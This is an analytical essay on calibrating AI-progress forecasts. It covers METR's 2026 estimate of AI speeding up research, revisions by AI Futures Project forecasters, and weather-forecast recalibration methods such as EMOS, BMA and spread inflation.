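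Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks people should have seen the result coming, partly because Anthropic's documentation for a new model had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more six weeks earlier. That is a fair criticism of anyone who was still surprised in November, but not of the August forecasts, which were made before the documentation came out.

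### Doubts about the 1.7x

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR team also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

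The published AECI scores fit more than one account of the past year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. METR rejects a jump alone, but a jump followed by a trend 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5x as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently, but thinks the whole pattern could be noise because the error bars are very big.

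According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a doubling of the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Part of AI progress comes from training models with more computing power, and METR is confident that growth in this computing power did not accelerate. Software would therefore have to improve two to three times as fast for AI overall to improve twice as fast. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10x. Anthropic employees reported about 12x in informal polls.

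Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions two steps in this reasoning, after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its trend, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24x as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments, so Tadepalli expects the added computing power to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI does.

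Tadepalli also finds the labour speed-up implausible. If AI made researchers 7x as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3x and an overall speed-up from AI of only 1.10x to 1.12x. The true figure is probably higher, as Tadepalli accepts. The survey covers a different company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

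Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that test scores reflect how well AI does real work. Extrapolating METR's time horizons with scores on the capabilities index gives the best AI an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Data on how people use AI inside two companies imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The size of this gap is disputed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the difference between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal tasks at a factor of only 2 or 3. Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that AI speeds up everything a laboratory does as much as test scores suggest, but they don't contradict METR's figures, which concern well-specified tasks at Anthropic.

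The AECI scores are good evidence that progress at Anthropic accelerated. Outsiders have much weaker evidence that AI caused most of that acceleration, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80% figure. If Tadepalli is right and the AI-driven speed-up is closer to 1.2x, the August forecast may have been nearly right.

### How much one miss can show

Suppose that 1.7x is right, and that Kokotajlo's simulated speed-ups follow a bell curve. The simulation puts 4% of the probability above 1.7x, which places that value 1.75 standard deviations above the centre. If the standard deviation should have been twice as large, 1.7x is only 0.875 standard deviations above the centre, and 19% of the probability lies above it. A speed-up of at least 1.7x is therefore almost five times as likely with the wider spread. Someone who had thought the two spreads equally likely would now give the wider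 one a probability of 83%.

This overstates the case for a wider spread, because it uses only the fact that the speed-up was at least 1.7x. The wider curve gets much of its 19% from speed-ups far above 1.7x, which METR's central estimate doesn't support. Comparing the heights of the curves at 1.7x itself corrects for this:

| Forecast | Chance of 1.7x or more | Height at 1.7x, relative to the original |
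|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 1 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 19% | 1.6 |
| Centre raised by 0.875 standard deviations | 19% | 3.2 |

By this measure, the miss raises the probability of the wider spread only from 50% to 61%. A forecast with the original spread and a higher centre fits the miss better, but only by a factor of two, so one outcome can't settle which forecast is right.

There are good reasons why the centre might have been too low. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable AI. If progress has sped up, at least one step must be stronger than Davidson had thought. Even someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour must then conclude that a given amount of effort produces more progress than expected.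 Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their own model's inputs and equations but reached no strong conclusion.

People also notice surprises more than successes, and few write about the AI Futures Model's many numbers that land near the median. Even if ten independent forecasts were all perfectly calibrated, there would be a 57% chance that at least one outcome fell in the top 4% or bottom 4% of its forecast range. Selection is less of a worry here because the project had named this kind of measurement in advance. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) listed studies of how much AI speeds up research first among the metrics to track in 2026.

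All three forecasters' versions of the model missed, but they share the same equations, so their misses aren't three independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and high test scores aren't independent confirmation either, for the same reason that the model's three anchors aren't independent of one another.

The error in METR's estimate weakens the evidence further. If this error is as large as the forecast's standard deviation, measurements vary more than the true speed-up does, and 11% of them would be at least this high even if the forecast were right. Doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises that figure to 22%. The ratio between the two probabilities is therefore two, down from almost five when measurement error is ignored. A ratio of two is some evidence against the published distribution, but far too little to justify doubling its spread.

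### Wide in the wrong place

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for superintelligence may not look too narrow, since each supposedly has more than a century between the 10th and 90th percentiles. That width is believable for Lifland, because the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives his range for AC alone as mid-2027 to 2085, almost 58 years, and superintelligence comes later still. But Kokotajlo, by August 2026, gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, so a range of a century for superintelligence would have to come almost entirely from cases in which progress stalls after AC.

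Nearly all of this width is on the late side. Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032, so the range extended five years before the median and more than fifty after it. Moving the late end from 2085 to 2185 would make the interval a century longer without making an early date any more likely, so a forecaster can easily be too confident about next year while being too uncertain about the 2080s. The November result was that too few runs were fast enough for AI to be already speeding up research a great deal in 2026.

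### Revisions as a second test

Nobody knows yet when AC will arrive, but we can already examine how the forecasts change. For an event with a fixed deadline, such as AC by the end of 2028, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities follow this rule:

probability today = E[probability next month]

If your forecast is 50% and you expect next month's evidence to raise it to 60% on average, you already have reason to say 60% today. The evidence may still change your forecast a lot, but you shouldn't be able to predict the direction.

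Median dates don't follow the rule exactly, because they can move later just because time passes and AC hasn't arrived. If AC had a steady 20% chance of arriving each year, its median date would always be about three years away, so it would move a year later with every year of waiting. A median moves earlier only if forecasters get news or change their minds.

The table follows one milestone at a time, using medians that the forecasters adjusted by hand after running their simulations:

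| Forecast | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | SAR, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 2027 |

The manual adjustments are large. In December, the simulation with Lifland's inputs gave late 2030, and Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages. The April revision was about as large, in the opposite direction.

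Most of the April revision came from measurements. The AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's time horizons and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that AC requires from three years to one, because he found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 so impressive. That change was a judgement about what AC requires, which no measurement could have settled, and it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

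The November update focused on SAR, which all the forecasters now thought would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. METR's report influenced them most. Because AC normally comes before SAR in the model, this implies that Lifland's AC forecast had moved at least two years earlier since August. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether such AI would soon master everything else. Data from other fields might be slow to collect, for example.

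The directions of these changes do not show a consistent bias. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their dates for the superhuman coder later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's own. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs about a year and a half earlier, and FutureSearch's forecaster moved from 2032 to 2031. Kokotajlo's three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, which would happen one time in four if earlier and later were equally likely each time.

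The size of the revisions can also show whether a forecaster is overreacting. If a calibrated forecaster starts at a probability p and keeps revising until the outcome is known, the squares of the changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again has already reached 0.27, with the event still undecided. A calibrated forecaster can exceed the average on one question, but someone who regularly exceeds it is overreacting.

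To apply this test properly, someone would have to collect the probability for one fixed deadline from every update. The earlier AI 2027 model provides one example. When Lifland corrected it, the share of runs with a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The square of that change is 0.06, a quarter of the total squared change we should expect over the forecast's whole life. Most of the change came from repairs to the code and the equations, which the original spread did not allow for.

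### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made predictions for particular months, and the AI Futures Project graded them in early 2026. For each quantity, the forecasters compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. They averaged the results within categories, then across categories, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The result depends on how one averages the predictions. The project's preferred methods gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the forecasters didn't want those to dominate the result.

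Individual results varied a great deal. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in the corrected simulation, but 0.66 times as fast as in the project's original graph, which contained an error.

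In August 2026 the forecasters raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from dropping some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been far off, rather than from faster AI progress. Actual revenue had also moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

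The grade for how much AI speeds up research changed the most. In early 2026 the speed-up was far behind the scenario, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, after METR's report, they calculated that it was five months ahead. AI had improved in between, but such a large reversal also shows how much the grade depends on whose estimate the forecasters use.

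None of these comparisons tests a model's spread. The scenario was a single story, based partly on simulations and partly on judgement, and it represented roughly the most likely course of events. The forecasters' median dates were later than the scenario's, so they should have expected slower progress than it described. The comparison of time horizons comes closest to testing a simulation, but it used a central run among those that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. It therefore showed that real progress had kept up with a fairly fast run. To test the spread, the forecasters would have had to find where the real time horizon fell within the full set of runs, and do the same for many other quantities.

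### Forecasts made by judgement

Several forecasters have scored predictions that people made by judgement, without simulation. We can't use these scores to test whether a Monte Carlo spread is too narrow, but they indicate which way people have been wrong.

Cotra's January 2026 prediction of time horizons started from the long-run trend. The best AI then had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40, in case the recent, faster trend continued. METR thought each of its 19 longest software tasks would take people more than eight hours. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, Cotra gave up on the forecast and guessed that the horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

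It isn't clear that Cotra's January forecast was wrong. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to its median and well inside its range. The comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks, and because companies have better models that they haven't released. But if 27 hours is about right, the January forecast was more accurate than the March correction.

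Todd scored a wider range of predictions in October 2026. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Todd had also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The outcomes for time horizons, the share of work tasks done with AI, and the revenue of AI companies were inside Todd's intervals or on course to be, though revenue may turn out lower than Todd expected.

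Three of five outcomes falling inside the intervals is weak evidence of overconfidence. If these were 80% intervals and the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside 26% of the time. The results aren't independent, because one fast year for AI affects all of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five forecasts are worth fewer than two independent ones, according to the formula used for related climate models.

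Other people's errors were also mostly underestimates of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion that July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Redwood Research describes a similar mistake by its forecaster, who had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. It now appears to be around 20 times as long.

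Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, according to Todd, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. In 2025, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. But so many of the misses were underestimates that a median set too low is a more natural explanation than a spread that was too narrow. Wider intervals would have included some of these results, but the median would have been just as far too low.

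Todd's explanation of the early misses shows how the two faults can be connected. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older trend, so Todd often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend. A forecaster with that kind of doubt needs an interval wide enough to include both trends, because neither trend leads to the halfway point.

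## Statistical recalibration and what it needs

When weather forecasters find that an ensemble's spread is wrong, they can recalibrate it without a better model, using a statistical correction learned from past pairs of forecast and outcome. Raw ensembles contain both bias and errors in spread, as Stockdale (2024) explains in *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts*, an ECMWF training lecture, so a good correction has to fix both. The gains can be large. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) found that corrected forecasts from a 1998 American model were better than uncorrected forecasts from ECMWF's 2005 model. Once ECMWF's forecasts were corrected too, they were again much better than the American ones.

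### Multiplying the spread

The simplest correction is inflation, which moves every run away from the ensemble mean by the same factor. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals have contained only 60% of outcomes, and the errors follow a bell curve with no bias. The middle 90% of a bell curve reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, and the middle 60% reaches 0.842. The forecaster's intervals reach 1.645 of the stated standard deviations but only 0.842 of the real ones, so the spread must grow by a factor of:

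1.645 / 0.842 = 1.95

An interval that reached two years either side of a central date would then reach 3.9 years.

The calculation goes wrong if the errors are biased. If the spread is right but the forecasts are too early by 1.39 standard deviations on average, the 90% intervals will again contain 60% of outcomes, but widening them by a factor of 1.95 would raise this to 97% instead of the intended 90%.

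Inflation also assumes that the error grows in proportion to the spread. If one ensemble is three times as wide as another, it will still be three times as wide after correction, whether or not its errors are larger.

### Ensemble model output statistics

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed a correction that drops both assumptions. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the runs with a bell curve:

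mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

This version suits ensembles whose runs are interchangeable. The runs Gneiting's team used came from different sources, so the team mostly gave each run its own weight instead of using the single b.

They chose the coefficients that gave the lowest average CRPS, the score for whole distributions, over recent forecasts. Maximum likelihood, the more usual method, made the intervals too wide. In a test on temperatures, its 66.7% intervals contained 72.7% of outcomes, compared with 68.6% for the CRPS method.

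Each coefficient describes a fault in the ensemble. If b is 1, a is the constant bias, so an ensemble that is always 2°C too cold needs an a of 2. A b below 1 means the ensemble exaggerates. Dirkson and Buehner constructed an ensemble like this. It would get a b of 0.5, and EMOS would correctly halve its spread.

The variance coefficients separate two kinds of error. c is the variance that remains even when all the runs agree, which comes from errors they share. d measures how much larger the squared error tends to be when the runs disagree more. The table shows three possible corrections of a narrow ensemble, with a standard deviation of 1, and a wide one, with a standard deviation of 3:

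| c | d | Narrow ensemble becomes | Wide ensemble becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The top row is inflation by 1.95, since 1.95² is 3.8. In the bottom row d is zero, so the spread carries no information about the error. The forecaster could discard the spread, keep the ensemble mean, and set the width of every forecast using past errors.

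This happened with a pressure forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia in May 2000, where c was 5.74 and d was 0.00. The corrected standard deviation was therefore √5.74, or 2.4 millibars, regardless of how far apart the runs were. The runs were unusually far apart, ranging from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, but the corrected interval with the same nominal coverage ran only from 1007.3 to 1011.9. Although the ensemble was too narrow on average, EMOS gave an interval shorter than the range of the runs in 28% of the pressure forecasts.

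However, a d near zero doesn't prove that the spread is uninformative, because near-duplicate runs can hide a useful signal. For most of the pressure forecasts, d was close to zero, but three of the five runs started from closely related data. When Gneiting and colleagues did not allow negative weights, two of these three runs dropped out. The variance of the remaining runs carried some information about the error, and d was mostly above zero.

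### Bayesian model averaging

EMOS always produces a single peak, even if the runs form two groups. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, proposed an alternative that preserves such groups. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) first corrects each run for bias and puts a bell curve around it. It then adds the curves together, weighting each by the estimated probability that its run is the best one. By the law of total variance:

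variance = variance between the runs + σ²

σ² is the variance of each bell curve, which the method estimates from past errors. A raw ensemble contains only the variance between the runs. This explains how an ensemble can be wider on difficult days and still be too narrow on nearly all of them.

In June 2000, two of the five runs forecast about 11°C for Packwood, Washington, and three forecast 17 to 19°C. The Bayesian model averaging (BMA) forecast had two peaks. The actual temperature, 19.5°C, was higher than all five runs forecast but inside the 90% BMA interval.

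The weights also account for duplication. One of the Packwood runs had the third-best record of the five but got only 3% of the weight, because it was nearly a copy of two better ones. Pooling the runs equally would have counted nearly the same forecast three times.

BMA is less good at correcting an ensemble that is too wide. In a simulation where the range of the runs contained 91% of outcomes instead of 66.7%, the BMA intervals still contained 72%.

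### How well the corrections worked

Both teams used the same two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, from a University of Washington ensemble. The ensemble ran one regional weather model five times, from starting states based on different weather centres' data. It operated on 102 days between January and June 2000. Each day's correction used only the most recent forecasts with known outcomes, covering 40 days for EMOS and 25 for BMA.

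The range of five calibrated runs should contain 66.7% of outcomes, so the table gives the coverage and average width of 66.7% intervals:

| | Temperature coverage | Width (°C) | CRPS (°C) | Pressure coverage | Width (mb) | CRPS (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 |
| Bias removed from each run | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 |
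| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 |
| BMA | 66.9% | 5.3 | 1.62 | 65.4% | 4.9 | – |

Removing only the bias made the pressure coverage worse, because it pulled the runs closer together. EMOS and BMA roughly doubled the width of the temperature intervals and did about equally well. The wider intervals were still informative, since BMA's 90% temperature intervals averaged 9.6°C wide, a third of the width of intervals based only on how much temperatures varied over the whole period.

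The coverage probably looks a little better than it would in real use. Both teams chose the length of the training period using the same days they used for the final test. For BMA, they chose the length at which the 90% intervals contained exactly 90% of temperatures. The test also covered only one spring in one region. But neither problem could plausibly account for a rise in coverage from 29% to 67%.

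These formulas are still useful despite neural networks. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) compared the two on ECMWF's two-day forecasts for German weather stations. The range of the 50 runs should have contained 96% of temperatures but contained only 58%. At the stations that supplied the training data, every correction, whether by formula or neural network, raised this to between 94% and 98%.

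The raw forecasts there had a CRPS of 1.14°C. EMOS with separate coefficients for each station lowered it to 0.86°C. Three kinds of network that used the same inputs, the mean and standard deviation of the runs, scored between 0.96 and 1.01. The advantage came from treating the stations separately, since EMOS with one set of coefficients for all stations scored 0.99. With 41 inputs, including cloud cover and altitude, the best network reached 0.76 and an extended version of EMOS reached 0.78. The extra inputs improved the forecasts more than the choice between EMOS and a network did. ECMWF also tested several methods on station forecasts, and EMOS gave the best results for every variable.

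### A large archive and a stable model

A month or so of data was enough for the University of Washington forecasts because the region supplied about 550 temperature readings a day. For pressure, EMOS improved as the training period grew to 30 days, stayed about the same up to 45, and then slowly got worse, presumably because the model's biases changed with the season. Hagedorn (2008) describes the same trade-off in *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, where forecasters want as many past cases as possible but also want them to come from a similar time of year.

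Other corrections need much more data. The networks in the German temperature comparison used nine years of it. Hamill and colleagues found that short-term temperature forecasts don't need a large archive, but that rain forecasts and longer-range temperature forecasts benefit from one.

A long archive is useful only if the model's errors stay much the same. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) warn in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, a review by European weather services and researchers, that upgrades to a weather model often change its errors. A correction based only on recent weeks eventually adapts to the new model, but it may do worse in the meantime.

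Weather services can avoid the problem by running the new model on past weather to produce "reforecasts". Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker used an archive of reforecasts from ECMWF's 2005 model in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts*. The archive contained 15 runs for one day a week, from September to the start of December, in each year from 1982 to 2001. Reforecasts take a great deal of computing power, which the service could otherwise use to improve the model.

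### A future that resembles the past

A correction can make forecasts worse when it is used outside the conditions it came from, as happened with wind speed in the German comparison. EMOS with separate coefficients for each station cut the CRPS from 0.99 to 0.63 metres per second at the stations that supplied the training data. Lakatos then applied it to other German stations, giving each one the coefficients of the most similar training station. The CRPS there rose from 0.97 to 1.07, so the uncorrected forecasts were better.

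Conditions can also change without a change of place. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, corrected forecasts for 2022 with EMOS, using the previous 60 days. They then counted how often the forecasts predicted temperatures above the local record for that month between 1979 and 2017. For the first week of the forecast, the results for two ensembles, ECMWF's and Google's WeatherNext 2, were:

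| | CRPS (°C) | Predicted records per actual record | Same, for one standard deviation above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.96 | 0.37 | – |
| WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | 0.69 | 1.97 | 6.7 |
| ECMWF, raw | 1.02 | 1.09 | – |
| ECMWF with EMOS | 0.82 | 2.81 | 12.5 |

EMOS improved both ensembles on the usual score. But ECMWF's raw ensemble had predicted about the right number of records, and the corrected one predicted almost three times too many. Most of the score comes from ordinary days, so a correction can improve the score while putting far too much probability beyond the record. Wang and colleagues did not establish how much of the excess came from the bell curve's shape rather than its centre or width.

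A second correction, fitted only to the probability of breaking the record, repaired the fault for WeatherNext 2 and brought the ratio to 0.97. This was possible because data from thousands of grid cells across the world's land showed how often records had fallen in the previous two months. The correction works only for that threshold.

### How many outcomes does inflation need?

Inflation has just one number to estimate, so it needs less data than EMOS or BMA. Suppose a forecaster has n past outcomes and divides each error by the standard deviation stated at the time. The estimated inflation factor is the square root of the average squared result. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with no bias, the true factor is:

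true factor = estimate × √(n / χ²)

Here χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n squared draws from a standard bell curve. The right-hand column below gives the resulting 90% range when the estimate is 1.95. The middle column is for a forecaster who knows only that 60% of outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals:

| Past outcomes | Range, counting only hits and misses | Range, using the size of each error |
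|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 to 6.9 | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| 200 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.1 |

With five outcomes, an interval of two years either way might need to widen to 2.6 years either way, or to 8.1. If the forecaster recorded only whether each outcome fell inside its interval, the original intervals could even be slightly too wide. With 200 outcomes, the forecaster can estimate the scaling factor well enough for most purposes.

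If the squared errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, though, 200 outcomes give only about as much information as 10 independent ones.

### Seasons, climate and one-off events

A winter forecast can be checked against only one outcome a year. Rerunning a seasonal model over 20 past winters gives 20 outcomes, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. Including outcomes from many places adds less information than it seems to, because a mild winter is often mild across a whole continent. Going back further adds winters from a cooler climate, when the model's errors may have been different.

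Projections for the 2080s can't yet be checked against outcomes. Researchers can compare a climate model with the past century, but the correction they learn from it may not hold in a much warmer world. A good record on short forecasts doesn't ensure good calibration over longer periods either. McGibbon and colleagues found that their network was well calibrated for the next week but not for yearly temperatures since 1940.

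Recalibration is even harder for an AI milestone that will happen at most once, such as the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC). By the time it arrives, nobody will need a forecast of its date. Until then, forecasters can only check the model's other predictions, such as how much AI speeds up research. METR's November 2026 estimate was about 1.75 standard deviations above the centre of Kokotajlo's forecast, if the forecast followed a bell curve. With that single error, the formula gives a 90% range of 0.9 to 28 for the inflation factor. Kokotajlo's spread might therefore have been slightly too wide or far too narrow, even assuming that the forecast had no bias.

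The models also change faster than outcomes arrive. The AI Futures Project replaced its timeline model in December 2025 and made large changes to the new one in August 2026. The project can start the current model in 2012, much as ECMWF reruns its model on past weather, but the project's forecasters chose the inputs knowing what had happened since.

Even a long record might not help, since AC is by definition a situation no company has yet been in. Wang and colleagues could repair their correction by counting past heat records, but AC has no past cases to count. Anyone who wants to inflate the spread of an AI forecast has to take the factor from a substitute, such as the record of forecasts in other fields.

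No one can estimate d for these models either. Lifland's 90% date for AC is 40 years later than Kokotajlo's, but there is no record of whether a wider spread in the AI Futures Model goes with a larger error.

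## Correcting AI forecasts when there is no archive

The AI Futures Project has no past outcomes to recalibrate its model against, so it has instead tried adjusting the model's output by judgement and discarding runs that don't match a new measurement. Forecasters can also test a model on quantities that become known sooner, or use an error rate from another field.

### Adjusting the output by hand

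In August 2026 the project's three forecasters each adjusted the model's forecasts for AC, in different directions. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later. Kokotajlo moved his a month earlier and became slightly more confident.

Halstead had reasons to expect an earlier AC and reasons to expect a later one. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The forecasting model's schedule for computing power was also eight months old and looked too cautious. Both suggest an earlier AC. On the other hand, engineers may get less help from AI that is technically able but unreliable or poorly aligned, and the forecasting model may leave out things nobody has thought of. None of these reasons implies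 a cut of exactly ten percentage points.

The size of the correction can be interpreted as the chance that the model's runs don't describe the real world at all and that AC arrives after 2035. Halstead's 60% follows if that chance is 14%, because 0.86 × 70% is 60%, and the 80% follows if it is 11%. A reader who thinks this scenario is twice as likely can redo the calculation.

The cut widened the forecast almost entirely at the late end. The model's 90% date was soon after January 2035, while Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead's final 90% date is January 2050. The 10% date is January 2027, only five months after the forecast came out, so it could not have been much earlier.

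Lifland had a precedent for lengthening a model's forecast. The AI 2027 model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he suspected the model had faults he couldn't name. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate and was glad he had made the change. He lengthened the new model's forecast too, but by less because that model had been tested more. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

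This precedent is weaker than it looks, because Lifland relied largely on newer modelling and no outcome had shown that 2030 was better. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before full coding automation. METR's November estimate of this speed-up was far above the newer model's forecast. All the forecasters then thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, which makes the old model's December 2028 look better than Lifland's correction.

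The evidence therefore favoured later forecasts in August and earlier ones in November. It gave little support to wider forecasts, at least of the kind the forecasters had produced. A spread that put more probability on fast progress would have fitted METR's estimate better, but Halstead had added the extra probability to the 2030s and 2040s.

Halstead handled the period after AC differently, by editing the runs. The model doesn't let AI speed up chip design or manufacture, so some runs take implausibly long to get from AC to an AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Halstead capped this stage in each run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. Each run also had a 25% chance of getting a six-month minimum, to allow for steps that can't overlap. These numbers are guesses too, but each one corrects a particular omission, so a critic can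 change it and see how the results change.

### Keeping only the runs that fit

In November, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its input distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched METR's evidence, in which AI sped up progress by 1.7x that month. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027.

This applies Bayes' theorem to a set of runs:

P(run | measurement) ∝ P(run) × P(measurement | run)

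The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". All runs start equally probable, because the computer drew them from the input distributions. The last factor is the probability of getting the measurement if the run describes the real world. A filter sets this factor to 1 for runs that match the measurement and 0 for the rest, so the matching runs share all the probability equally.

Filtering also changes the model's estimates of things nobody measured. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The forecasters got a later date, July or September 2027, by extending the recent trend in research taste. Filtering is one reason for the difference. Another is that the filtered runs include further acceleration from automation, which the extrapolation leaves out.

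When the project also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because a higher figure for May implies slower growth between May and November. In a run that goes from 1.1x in May to 1.7x in November, the part of the speed-up above 1x grows from 0.1 to 0.7, so it doubles every 2.1 months. If the run starts from 1.2x instead, the doubling time is 3.3 months. At those rates, the first run reaches 10x about 8 months after November and the second about 12 months after.

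New data should usually narrow a forecast. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about AC. The project replied that on average it should, but that slow progress could increase the uncertainty by spreading the probability over more distant years. The law of total variance supports this, since the average variance after seeing the data can't exceed the variance before. But that limit on the average holds only if the model gives the right probabilities for the data, and METR's estimate is a reason to doubt that it does.

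Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs had a speed-up of at least 1.7x, so filtering 10,000 of them leaves fewer than 400. If one in ten of those also matched the figure for May, about 40 would remain, and a 50% probability calculated from them would have a standard error of eight percentage points. More runs can fix this, since up to 10,000 out of 250,000 would pass the November filter.

This correction can't fix the treatment of METR's estimate as exact. That estimate implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x, but METR's own range implies anywhere from 1.2x to 2.4x. A filter that keeps only runs close to 1.7x moves the estimated speed-up all the way from the forecast's centre to 1.7x. If METR's error is as large as the forecast's spread, and both follow bell curves, Bayes' theorem would move it only halfway.

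The survivors also tend to have unusual inputs, drawn from the ends of the ranges, where the forecasters had the least evidence. A triangular distribution might have left no survivors, while a heavy-tailed one would have left more, with more extreme inputs. The distribution's shape barely affects the median of the original forecast, but it can largely determine the filtered forecast.

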